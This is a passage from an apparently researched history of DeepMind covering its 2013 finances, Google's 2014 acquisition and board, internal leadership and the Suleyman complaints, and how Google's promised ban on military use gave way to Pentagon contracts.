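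DeepMind lost about £6.6 million in 2013, though this figure is less certain than the cash balance. DeepMind filed a shortened balance sheet with no profit and loss account, as the law allowed small companies to do. The accounts were also unaudited, and Google's nominees were running the board by the time the company filed them in August 2014. If the figure is about right, DeepMind had enough cash to last almost five years at its 2013 rate, or more than a year and a half if it had tripled its spending.

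But Hassabis planned to spend faster than DeepMind had in 2013. The company had fewer than 100 employees when Google bought it and over 500 a few years later. Business Insider found that it lost £54.3 million in 2015 and spent £44.3 million on payroll and related costs. The cash it had at the end of 2013 would have covered about seven months of losses at that rate. By 2019 the annual loss was £477 million, according to DeepMind (2020), and the same cash would have lasted less than four weeks.

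These later losses are an imperfect guide to what an independent DeepMind would have spent. Google could afford to let the lab hire quickly and pay well, whereas an independent company would have had to spend more carefully. Still, DeepMind was competing with Google and Facebook for the same few researchers, and it would have needed far more computing power to scale up its experiments.

The *Book review* on LessWrong, which draws on Mallaby's biography, gives some support to the view that money was a constraint. It reports that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 and that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. The reviewer doubted that Musk, who also tried to buy DeepMind, could have raised enough without Thiel, but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent lab could raise the money, though with difficulty.

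The accounts do not contradict this, but they show that any "constraint" did not leave DeepMind short of cash at the end of 2013. Even if Thiel had stopped investing, others still put in at least £18 million that year. Some of that may have arrived only with the share issue of 2 December, so the founders could have felt short of money for much of the year and still ended it with £32 million. They seem to have chosen much faster growth with Google's money over slower growth with investors' money, so this evidence does not support calling the sale a rescue.

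The investors also had a reason to favour selling. At the $600 million price that Business Insider assumed, each share was worth about $36.60, roughly forty times what a series A investor had paid. Hodson's figure of a 5,000% return is somewhat higher. Founders Fund would have received about $164 million for its shares. Staying independent would have meant asking these investors to give up a certain profit for a larger but much riskier one.

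### The filings of December 2013 and January 2014

In the eight weeks before the sale closed, DeepMind changed its articles and the rights attached to its shares. The filing list at Companies House shows new shares on 2 December, resolutions filed on 16 December, a notice of changed share rights on 19 December, and further resolutions filed on 23, 27 and 31 January.

Companies have a month to report a change in share rights and 15 days to file a special resolution. If DeepMind met these deadlines, the change in rights took effect between 19 November and 19 December, and shareholders passed the resolutions filed on 23 January no earlier than 8 January. They could have passed those filed on 27 and 31 January before or after the takeover on 24 January.

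The two likely reasons for the changes are new investors and preparation for a sale. New investors often ask for particular rights, and the December filings came just after a share issue. Companies preparing for a sale also tend to revise their articles, for example to settle how the proceeds will be divided between classes of shares, or to let a majority of shareholders force the rest to sell. Preparation for a sale fits the January filings better, but the list of documents does not show what the shareholders agreed.

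If the usual voting rules applied and Thiel's Founders Fund already held more than a quarter of the votes, the fund could have blocked the changes to the company's articles. In that case, it must have supported them or at least not opposed them.

By September 2014 DeepMind no longer had a separate class of shares for investors. Its 2014 annual return lists a single class of 16,406,358 ordinary shares, with full rights to vote, receive dividends and share in the company's assets. That is about 900,000 more than after the December issue. An ordinary explanation would be that employees exercised options at the time of the sale.

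If the parties wrote limits on Google's power into DeepMind's articles, those limits would probably be in the January resolutions. The filing list doesn't show whether they did, but Hodson's source described a separate contract.

### Google's directors, 2014 to 2023

Hassabis, Suleyman, Legg, Nosek, Tallinn and Swanson all left the board on Friday 24 January, two days before Google confirmed the purchase to the press. Suleyman also resigned as secretary. The company did not file the founders' resignations until 3 February, so the public could not see the change at once.

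None of the three new directors came from DeepMind. Kenneth Yi, an American attorney, gave Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, as his address. Graham Law gave Google's Dublin offices. Daniel Brunton, a solicitor, had the same London address as the new company secretary, a subsidiary of the law firm Taylor Wessing.

The share transfers seem to have taken longer to record. The 2014 return includes transfers dated 17 March, almost two months after the takeover. A company normally registers a transfer only once the buyer has paid stamp duty, so this delay does not show that Google paid for the shares late or that the old shareholders kept any control in the meantime.

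Later changes replaced one Google nominee with another. On 16 November 2015 Law resigned and Ronan Harris took his place; Paul Manicle, also based at the Dublin office, joined and left the board on the same day. Brunton left in June 2016. For the next six years, which included most of the period when DeepMind's leaders were negotiating for independence, the only directors were Harris and Yi, both from Google. Harris left in October 2022. Yi was the sole director for nine weeks, until Valentine Bohan, another Dublin executive, joined the board.

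Yi has been a director since the purchase, including during the independence talks and the merger with Google Brain, but published histories of DeepMind hardly mention him. They all mention Hassabis, who was a director for just over three years and ran the lab for more than twelve years after leaving the board.

The merger did not change the board. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, lists Yi and Bohan as the directors and describes the merger as an "internal alignment of priorities" with no effect on the company's operations. All of the company's £1,527 million turnover came from research and development for other parts of the group, and it paid a £175 million dividend. Its staff were on the payroll of other Alphabet companies.

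The same report lists Google LLC as an intermediate parent between DeepMind and Alphabet. DeepMind Technologies Limited was therefore legally a subsidiary of Google by then, even if Alphabet's financial reporting had suggested a separate business. The ownership in earlier years is harder to follow. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a page on a site that repackages company data, lists DeepMind Holdings Limited as the sole shareholder and gives November 2019 as the date when Alphabet ceased to be the registered controller. But the site shows only one current officer, while Companies House shows three, so its dates need checking against the original filings. A transfer between companies in the same group would still have left Alphabet in ultimate control.

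The directors' report also suggests that the statutory board did little from day to day. The directors delegated operational decisions to management, which reported to Alphabet's board on research collaborations, business relationships and compliance. DeepMind's own directors then received the same information.

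## Who made the decisions inside the lab?

Hassabis set DeepMind's research agenda and overall direction. Suleyman handled most dealings with outsiders and ran the Applied division, which looked for practical uses of the research. Legg led on scientific and safety questions. After January 2014 all three did this as managers, not directors. Their authority depended on Google leaving them alone, which it mostly did until late 2018.

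### How the founders divided the work

Hassabis had the strongest position. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Page was the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss, and that many employees felt more attached to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. This gave him power that no company document records. If he had left after falling out with Google, some of the researchers it had paid for might have followed him, perhaps to Facebook or Apple. But Hodson considered him unlikely to leave, and the threat was weaker if Google thought he never would.

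Suleyman's work was more varied. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) described him as a key public face of the company, who spoke to officials and at events about the promise of AI and the ethical limits it needed. He built the health team into a unit of 100 people. He also sat on an outside panel Google created to consider ethical questions about AI, and reportedly on a smaller internal group that vetted particular projects.

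Applied was meant to turn research into products. In Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, a podcast transcript from January 2022, Suleyman described a core of researchers and supporting engineers, surrounded by applied staff who took breakthroughs to market. He said Google was DeepMind's only customer, though the health team also had agreements with NHS hospitals. DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017, according to Hodson, but spent £200 million on staff.

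Suleyman's best-known project for Google used DeepMind's algorithms to cool its data centres. DeepMind claimed in 2016 to have cut the energy bill by 40%, but Suleyman put the saving at 30% in the podcast. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, since Google had been using algorithms to run its data centres before DeepMind existed. One Google employee thought DeepMind mainly wanted the publicity. Suleyman also hoped to do similar work for National Grid, the British utility, but the talks ended without a deal.

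According to *DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman comes out of hiding* (Shead, 2019), Suleyman also led the company's ethics work. He was therefore responsible both for finding uses for DeepMind's technology and for considering whether those uses were acceptable. This gave him a conflict of interest, though it also had an advantage, because an ethics team with no connection to the products may hear about problems too late. In July 2017 the UK's data regulator found that the Royal Free Hospital in London had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records for Streams, an app developed by Suleyman's health team. He apologized at the time.

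Legg's authority is the hardest to define, because it seems to have come from his expertise and not from running a large division. Suleyman said on the Greylock podcast that Legg had collected 65 definitions of intelligence during his doctorate and combined them into one. That turned a philosophical question into an engineering problem, because researchers could measure whether their systems were becoming more intelligent. Suleyman said this was probably what first made him optimistic that AI was tractable.

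Legg's interest in safety also predates DeepMind. He and Hassabis met at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. None of this shows that Legg could have stopped a project he considered dangerous if Hassabis wanted to continue.

### The executive committee and the Sunday meetings

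DeepMind had an executive committee, and the company's three founders also reportedly met in private on Sundays. If they settled important questions at those meetings, the committee may often have been discussing decisions the founders had already made.

Private meetings of this kind are common among founders, who may need to disagree out of their staff's sight. They also make a company's decisions hard to reconstruct, because the company register has no record of what was said.

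Neither the founders nor the committee had the statutory board's legal powers. After the sale, Google's directors could by default overrule any decision the founders made, even one the committee had endorsed.

### How DeepMind chose its research

DeepMind's researchers spent much of their time on open-ended questions, often of their own choosing. Management decided when to suspend some of this work and form a "strike team", according to the TBPN Digest summary. The team moved to a single shared codebase and worked towards one defined result. DeepMind produced both AlphaGo and AlphaFold this way. Hassabis had brought the method from the video game industry, where a studio must eventually stop experimenting and finish the game.

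The method let researchers pursue unusual ideas for months, but management made the largest decisions. Hassabis and his senior colleagues decided which ideas deserved a strike team and when to form one. Mallaby credits this method, which Google Brain lacked, with much of the success of the two labs' merger.

DeepMind also had an internal leaderboard, on which teams of programmers competed to produce the best-performing program in various simulated environments. A leaderboard makes it easy to compare different approaches, but it favours problems that produce a score. Some current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson they doubted the lab could reach AGI this way. A program playing a game gets immediate feedback on whether it is winning, but real life seldom provides such clear feedback, so skill at games may not carry over to it.

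Suleyman later partly supported the critics in his Greylock interview. He said that DeepMind's key breakthrough had been to show how powerful systems could become by playing against themselves in simulated environments with a clear reward, but that the advance that "took my breath away" was OpenAI's work on language. That work used very large amounts of computing power to scale up a technique invented at Google. His remarks do not show that DeepMind's leaders chose badly given what they knew at the time. AlphaGo had succeeded about a decade earlier than experts predicted, and few laboratories would have abandoned the approach that produced it.

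### Permission to publish

DeepMind recruited many of its researchers from universities, where careers depend on published papers. Some of them complained to Hodson that they had to get through layers of internal approval before they could submit work to a conference or journal. DeepMind's reason was that it had to proceed carefully to avoid scaring the public with the prospect of AGI.

DeepMind probably also had a commercial reason to control when its researchers published, whether or not their results were alarming. Hodson described favourable publicity as one of the lab's sources of leverage over Google, and one that it constantly had to replenish. The lab timed its announcements carefully to remind Alphabet's executives how much it added to their reputation.

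DeepMind itself ran the approval process that researchers complained about in 2019. Nothing in Hodson's account suggests that Google was blocking papers. More independence from Google would not by itself have made publishing easier, and might have made publicity even more important to the lab.

DeepMind tightened its publication rules after the merger and gave a different kind of reason. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. Hodson had warned in 2019 that too much secrecy could weaken employees' loyalty. Researchers at Zeki, a firm that tracks the movement of AI talent, made a similar suggestion in 2026, when they found that DeepMind was losing staff to rivals and that a quarter of those who had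 left in the previous year had gone to Anthropic. The timing fits Hodson's warning but does not show that the publication rules drove staff out, because people also change jobs for money or for a better chance of reaching AGI.

### The trading team

DeepMind's leaders sometimes started projects without asking Google. About 20 researchers reportedly worked on algorithms for trading in financial markets, although Google had not approved the project. In the more dramatic headline of the TBPN Digest summary, Hassabis "secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind" to beat Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm famous for trading by mathematical methods.

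"Hedge fund" may be an overstatement, because a hedge fund normally manages investors' money and a team that writes trading algorithms need not. But Hassabis was interested in Renaissance. Mallaby recalled that their first substantial conversation was about the firm, particularly Peter Brown, who had studied AI under Geoffrey Hinton before applying it to the markets.

Trading might have appealed to DeepMind because the lab wanted more independence. Nearly all of its income came from other parts of Alphabet, which could decide to pay less, while trading profits would have come from outside. This motive is an inference, and Hassabis may simply have found the markets an interesting problem with an unusually clear measure of success. Either way, the profits would have belonged to a company that Google owned.

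The decision to set up the team was later reversed. DeepMind evidently had a lot of day-to-day freedom for a subsidiary, since it could assign 20 researchers to a project Google had not agreed to. But the secrecy suggests that Hassabis did not think he had the right to do this, or at least did not want to test whether he did. Some of the secrecy may have had nothing to do with Google, because trading firms also hide their methods from competitors.

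### The complaints against Suleyman

In August 2019 Turner and Bergen reported for Bloomberg that Suleyman had been "placed on leave" after controversy over some of the projects he led. A DeepMind spokeswoman said he was taking time out after ten hectic years, but did not explain further. Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019) reported that the company also called the decision mutual and said it expected him back by the end of the year.

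Readers could reasonably have concluded that the trouble was about patient data, because Google had announced in late 2018 that it would move the Streams team into its own health division, and Suleyman had lost day-to-day control of the unit. When he announced in December 2019 that he was joining Google, Shead wrote that the reason for his departure was unclear and that some people suspected tensions between the two companies. Hassabis publicly praised him for helping to establish DeepMind and for starting a series of collaborations with Google.

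Google and DeepMind gave a fuller explanation only in January 2021, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties following complaints that he bullied staff. In a joint statement, they confirmed that employees had raised concerns about his management style and that an external lawyer had helped look into them. They said that, as a result, he had undertaken professional training and was no longer managing large teams. The statement appears in The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*, a republished CNBC report.

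The lawyer's report was reportedly about 25 pages long, and the companies declined to say what it concluded. Olson later wrote in a column that an outside law firm had found Suleyman bullied staff, and that DeepMind removed him from his management role shortly afterwards.

Hassabis reportedly recused himself from the case, which was sensible given their long friendship. Many companies would send a complaint about a founder to independent directors, but DeepMind had none, because both of its directors worked for Google. Google probably had a large say in the outcome, which would also explain why the two companies issued a joint statement, but both points are inferences.

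An anonymous source told CNBC that staff had also made a number of complaints to a member of the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work. That panel operated from 2016 to 2018, so unless staff approached a former member, the complaints came well before Suleyman's leave. Eileen Burbidge, an investor who had sat on the panel, told CNBC that she was glad the companies had taken the claims seriously but remained a fan of Suleyman.

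### Suleyman's version

Suleyman has apologized publicly at least twice. He told the Wall Street Journal that he accepted feedback that he had driven people too hard and that his management style was at times not constructive. He added, "I apologize unequivocally to those who were affected."

On the Greylock podcast a year later, he said that a couple of colleagues had complained about his management style in 2017 and 2018. He said he had "really screwed up", had been demanding and relentless, and had created a very rough environment for some people with his unreasonable expectations. He had been working with a coach, who had recently interviewed some of the people who reported to him at DeepMind.

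The interviewer, Hoffman, was a close friend of Suleyman's and was welcoming him to Greylock, the investment firm where Hoffman was a partner. Hoffman raised the subject himself but did not ask how many people had complained or what the lawyer had found. The apology is good evidence that Suleyman accepts that he treated people badly, but weaker evidence of how badly he treated them or how many people he treated that way.

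### What is in dispute

The accounts differ mainly on how serious the complaints were. Suleyman spoke of complaints from a couple of colleagues over about two years, while Business Insider reported that the investigation followed years of internal complaints. Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021) summarizes Business Insider's findings, which describe a pattern of bullying and public humiliation, as well as at least two confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. A settlement is not an admission of guilt, and both versions could be based on the same two formal complaints. But payments that large are hard to explain if he was merely impatient, and confidentiality would have kept the recipients from giving their side.

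It is also unclear how voluntary the leave was. "Placed on leave" suggests an order, whereas DeepMind called the decision mutual and Suleyman called it a break to recharge. These descriptions do not necessarily conflict, since an executive facing an investigation may agree to take leave because he expects to be ordered to otherwise. Tech Brew dates the leave to July 2019, while BusinessLIVE's *Deepmind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set for role at Google* (2019) gives August, perhaps because the news came out then.

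The companies' later statement undermines Bloomberg's original explanation that controversy over Suleyman's projects led to his leave, but does not rule it out. Google may also have been unhappy with the health work, and losing that unit had already weakened his position.

When Mustafa Suleyman moved to Google, he gained a senior title at a much larger company but lost most of his power to give orders. He became a vice-president, which Tech Brew pointed out put him two steps below Pichai. At DeepMind he had run a division, but the companies described his new role, working on AI policy and regulation, as that of an "individual contributor", a term for an employee who does not manage others. BusinessLIVE reported that he would move to the United States for the job, after an earlier plan to send him to California had reportedly fallen through.

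Matt Whaley, an official of the union Unite who had advised DeepMind staff on bullying and harassment, told Olson that staff were unusually afraid of raising concerns with management and were discouraged by how the lab had seemed to protect executives in the past. DeepMind declined to comment. Separately, Fortune (2022) relayed a Financial Times report that the lab took seven months to resolve a former employee's complaint that a senior researcher had sexually harassed her. DeepMind said that it had investigated thoroughly and dismissed him without severance pay, and it apologized for what she had experienced.

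## What did DeepMind obtain when it sold itself to Google?

DeepMind's shareholders received about $650 million. Google also promised the founders that the lab would stay in London and run its own affairs, that an ethics and safety board would oversee its technology, and that nobody would use that technology for military purposes. The contracts are private, so outsiders know of these promises only from people involved in the sale and the reporters who interviewed them. The lab is still in London, but since 2025 Google has supplied the American military with Gemini, the family of AI models that Google DeepMind builds.

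### How DeepMind came up for sale

Hassabis met Musk in 2012 at a conference that Thiel's investment fund organized, and later visited him at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, describes the visit in *The control key* (2023). Over lunch, Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Metz, Weise and colleagues reported in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Hassabis warned Musk that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars, and that Musk soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

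Musk's investment may have helped attract Google. According to the *Book review* on LessWrong, he bragged about it to Larry Page. Page also saw a demonstration of DeepMind's Atari program.

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues wrote that he changed his mind when big technology companies began competing for researchers. In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students in Toronto published striking results with neural networks and then auctioned their services. DeepMind bid against Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu but soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google. The price for the three researchers was about twice what DeepMind had in the bank at the end of that year.

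Three people familiar with the matter told Metz and colleagues that by then Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating. According to Hodson, he had an alternative to selling, having sketched out a business model in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its research. He could therefore refuse a buyer whose terms he disliked.

The founders reportedly asked about research budgets and safety before they discussed price. This was sensible, because a buyer who has already agreed a price has less reason to concede anything else. But unlike a higher price, a promise about safety costs the buyer nothing at signing, so the buyer's willingness to make one was weak evidence that it would keep it.

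### The offers from Facebook and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did. Metz and colleagues reported that he would not accept their two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. The *Book review* on LessWrong, which draws on Mallaby's biography, says DeepMind also turned Facebook down because Hassabis came away from talking to Zuckerberg convinced that Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

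Both reasons could be true. If the conditions were decisive, the founders gave up money for safety. But if Zuckerberg's lack of enthusiasm mattered more, Hassabis might have refused Facebook even if it had offered an ethics board, because a lab with little income depends on an owner who will keep paying for research.

The details of Musk's proposal are less clear. Business Insider, summarizing Isaacson's biography, reported that Musk approached Hassabis in 2013 to talk him out of selling to Google, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Musk tried to finance a rival purchase with Luke Nosek, who sat on DeepMind's board and whose firm, Founders Fund, was the company's largest shareholder. Their bid never reached the board. Either they failed to raise the money or Hassabis turned Musk down before they made a formal offer.

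Musk reportedly proposed that Tesla or SpaceX absorb DeepMind, but the evidence for this is thin. Phillips (2026), in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google*, wrote that Musk warned Hassabis about corporate control of AGI and offered a path through the two companies, but could not guarantee as much computing power as Google. Phillips writes about shares for an investment site and does not give a source. He also describes DeepMind as lacking capital in January 2014, when it had plenty of cash. In any case, Musk ran both companies, so his proposal would still have left a single corporation in control of AGI.

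In a passage from Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* quoted by her publisher, Pan Macmillan, the founders declined Musk's offer before Hassabis got an email from Google. But in Isaacson's account, Musk tried to stop a deal with Google that was already under way. Musk may have made two approaches, an early offer and a late attempt to outbid Page. The LessWrong reviewer found that Mallaby says little about why DeepMind refused Musk, and that other sources conflict on which buyer offered the lab more autonomy.

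### Why Google accepted the founders' terms

Most accounts of the sale come from DeepMind's side, but Mallaby also quotes Don Harrison, a lawyer who advised Google on acquisitions. The founders' terms were a big problem for Harrison, who had to persuade Google's board to pay a high price and accept a structure that weakened its control over DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Google's leaders were willing to think about AI safety but preferred to do so themselves.

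Harrison was also not sure that a company could legally sign a contract that stopped it from pursuing its shareholders' best interests, and he feared that shareholders would sue. He warned Page and Sergey Brin that nobody had made an arrangement like this before. They shared his concerns at first, but eventually sided with Hassabis.

Harrison believed Google gave way because it wanted Hassabis as much as it wanted the lab. In as many as half of its acquisitions, Google did not mind if the chief executive or founder left. But it saw Hassabis as the future of its AI strategy, and Harrison said it would never have agreed to the structure otherwise.

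Harrison gave this account after Hassabis had become one of the most powerful people at Google, which may have affected his memory of how much the company had always valued Hassabis. His account of the legal worry is more convincing because it does not flatter anyone. If he is right, the founders' terms depended heavily on Google's need for Hassabis and on the goodwill of Page and Brin, who had overruled their own adviser.

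### What Google promised

The Information published the first report of a safeguard on the day Google confirmed the purchase. Citing two people familiar with the deal, it said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to ensure that nobody abused DeepMind's technology. Most of the other terms emerged years later. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, wrote in Transformer in July 2026 that Hassabis had said the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes".

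| Reported term | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| The lab stays in London | Mallaby |
| The lab operates autonomously, with its own recruitment and culture | Mallaby; Hodson wrote that it would be a separate entity |
| Google provides money and computing power | Hodson; the *Book review* on LessWrong |
| An ethics and safety board oversees the technology | The Information, then Jaan Tallinn, Hodson, Metz and colleagues and Mallaby |
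| Google cannot take control of the lab's intellectual property on its own | Hodson |
| No military use | Hassabis, quoted in Transformer; Metz and colleagues; Mallaby |
| No use for intelligence purposes | Hassabis, quoted in Transformer |

People often describe the last two terms as a promise that Google would not use the technology for weapons or surveillance, but that wording is closer to the AI principles Google published in 2018. The promise Hassabis described was broader than a ban on weapons, because armies also use AI for logistics, translation and paperwork. It may have been narrower than a ban on surveillance, because police forces and private companies carry out surveillance that is not intelligence work.

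The accounts of the board also differ. Metz and colleagues described an independent board of technologists and ethicists. Mallaby wrote that it would include DeepMind's founders and some eminent outsiders, and that its purpose was to dilute Google's control. A board that included the founders could be independent of Google, but not of DeepMind. If Hassabis wanted to release a system that outsiders considered dangerous, he would have taken part in the board's decision.

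Lessonist's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), a reader's summary of *Supremacy*, also describes the military ban and the ethics board as strict conditions of the sale. It adds that Google soon abandoned the board.

### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Only Hodson reported a separate contract about AGI. His anonymous source told him that senior barristers in London had drawn up the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, and that both parties signed it in the year before the acquisition. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever the lab might create it. The source said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and dangerous technology.

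This is a much stronger safeguard than the ones other sources described. The Information's sources told it about a board to prevent abuse, and Tallinn spoke of one that would "oversee and consult" DeepMind's operations. A body with control could refuse what an overseer could only object to. The section on reliability covers whether other evidence supports Hodson's source, but even if the source was entirely right, the article leaves out most of what a lawyer would need to know.

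Hodson does not name the people who signed. "Both parties" presumably means Google and DeepMind, but the founders could also have signed in their own names. That might have protected them more, because Google was about to own DeepMind and would then control the other party to the contract.

Hodson also does not report how the contract defined AGI or who would decide whether DeepMind had built it. Under the usual definition, which Hodson used, people could argue for years about whether a particular system qualifies. Suppose the lab produced a system that could do most office work but could not make scientific discoveries. Google might call it a product and start selling it, while the Ethics Board might call it AGI and claim control. If Google had the right to decide, it could keep the board from ever gaining power, whereas the board could use that right to claim control of almost anything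 the lab made.

It is also unclear what "core" would cover, because engineers might build AGI from many parts, some of which Google had already put into its own products. If the agreement covered only the finished system, Google could still use the parts and perhaps assemble something similar itself. Covering the parts as well would have given the board a say over much of Google's ordinary business, which Google seems unlikely to have accepted.

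Voting rules would matter just as much, but Hodson did not report the board's size, who appointed its members, or whether anyone could remove them. If all three founders sat on it, as his second source claimed, they would have a majority on a board of five, but the other members could outvote them on a board of seven. He also did not report how ties would be resolved, whether the board could act without Google's members, or how long the agreement would last.

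Hodson wrote cautiously about these terms, but some who repeated his findings did not. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* said that the board would have "sole control" of any AGI. Its headline said that DeepMind itself would have this control, which would be true only if the founders could outvote the rest of the board. The website also assumed that the contract now applied to Alphabet, which Google had created after signing it.

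### How much did Google pay?

Reports of the price range from $400 million to £400 million, and much of the difference comes from the currency. The figures below are converted at about $1.65 to the pound, the rate in late January 2014.

| Reported price | In pounds | In dollars | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million to $500 million | £242 million to £303 million | $400 million to $500 million | AFP, from other press reports |
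| More than $500 million | More than £303 million | More than $500 million | The Information |
| $600 million | £364 million | $600 million | Hodson |
| $650 million | £394 million | $650 million | Metz and colleagues; Mallaby |
| £400 million | £400 million | $660 million | The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*; The Times Magazine |

The figures of £400 million and $650 million are therefore the same price, allowing for rounding. The Information's "more than $500 million" is also consistent with that price. Only the lower press estimates and Hodson's $600 million need another explanation.

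The founders' payouts support the higher figure of $650 million. Mallaby reports that Hassabis made $136 million from the sale, Suleyman $34 million and Legg $29 million, which are the amounts that their shareholdings in the company register would have earned at that price. The match is so close that Mallaby may have calculated the payouts from the register, in which case they are not separate evidence. But if he learned them from the founders or from other documents, they are strong evidence that the shareholders received $650 million between them.

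Hodson's figure of $600 million may be a price of $650 million minus DeepMind's own cash. A buyer also gets the money in a company's bank account, so people sometimes subtract it when they quote a price. DeepMind had about £32 million ($53 million), which would leave $597 million. The match may be a coincidence, and Hodson may simply have had a rounder estimate.

Some of the price may also have depended on the founders and early employees staying. They had to wait until an "earn-out" date to leave with their money from the sale, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years. Anyone who counted only the money due at once would have given reporters a lower figure in 2014. A simpler possibility is that someone wrote a dollar sign in front of a price in pounds.

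These figures probably don't include the research spending Google promised, which soon mattered more than the price. Mallaby writes that DeepMind's annual staff costs reached $260 million not long after the sale. That matches the £200 million Hodson gave for 2017, so by "not long" Mallaby means about three years. At that rate, Google would spend as much on DeepMind's staff in two and a half years as it had paid for the company.

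### Did DeepMind turn down a higher offer?

Tallinn, an investor who has funded research into the dangers of AI, told The Guardian for an article published in January 2017 that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms". He said DeepMind chose it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. But he said this was to the best of his knowledge and that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations".

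The caveat is surprising because Tallinn was one of DeepMind's six statutory directors until the day Google took over, and directors would normally expect to see the competing offers for their company. Perhaps Hassabis and a few colleagues handled the talks and told the rest of the board only what it needed to know. Tallinn's statement is still second-hand, and because he cared about AI safety, he may have been inclined to see it as a large factor in the decision.

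Later accounts support him on the money. Metz and colleagues also described Facebook's offer as more lucrative for the founders. More importantly, Hassabis, who did take part in the negotiations, discussed in a February 2026 interview with Fortune why he had sold to Google despite a higher offer from Facebook. Having turned down money makes Hassabis look good, but inventing the offer would have been risky because Zuckerberg could have denied it.

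It is less clear who would have received the extra money. Metz and colleagues describe a "bigger payout to DeepMind's founders", which may not mean a higher price for the company. Facebook could have offered the founders large bonuses for joining while paying shareholders no more than Google did. The founders would then have borne the loss themselves. If Facebook had offered more for every share, most of the loss would have fallen on the other shareholders, who owned 69% of the company, and it would be harder to explain why they accepted Google's offer.

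Tallinn's "partly" also matters because Google offered both the ethics board and the computing power that the LessWrong reviewer thought decisive. The choice alone therefore can't show which of the two Hassabis would have given up.

### What became of the ban on military use?

Google later made broader public commitments. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google abandoned the project, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The same year, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance, and DeepMind pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The principles covered all of Google's AI, not only DeepMind's, but they did not rule out other kinds of military work. Because they were company policy, Google could change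 them without anyone else's approval.

Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. TechCentral's *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025) called the pledge one of the firm's most important ethical stances. Hassabis, who in 2013 had insisted on the ban on military use, co-wrote the blog post explaining the change. The post cited global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision.

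Military contracts soon followed. IBTimes UK reported that in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform powered by Gemini and open to all defence staff. In March 2026 Google provided Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks with less supervision, for the Pentagon's unclassified work. On 27 April Google signed a contract for classified work that allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that more than 600 Google employees, many from DeepMind, had asked Pichai the same day to reject any such deal.

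One clause of the contract, quoted in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, states that the Pentagon "should not" use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons unless humans supervise them properly. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Another clause denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder. A Google spokesperson described the deal as an extension of an existing agreement and said the company still opposed those two uses without human oversight.

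If Hassabis described the 2014 promise accurately, it banned all military use, including a chatbot that helps Pentagon staff write reports, so the launch of GenAI.mil was inconsistent with it. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, so Google would have a weak argument that Gemini is its own product and falls outside a promise about technology "coming out of DeepMind". It would have a better defence if the promise had expired or the parties had agreed to drop it, perhaps at the time of the merger, but none of the published accounts describes such an agreement.

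The ban may have lapsed in practice even earlier. Google supplies cloud computing and AI tools to Israel under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the customers include Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Google has maintained that it did not intend the project for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. Public reports do not establish how much of the technology came from DeepMind.

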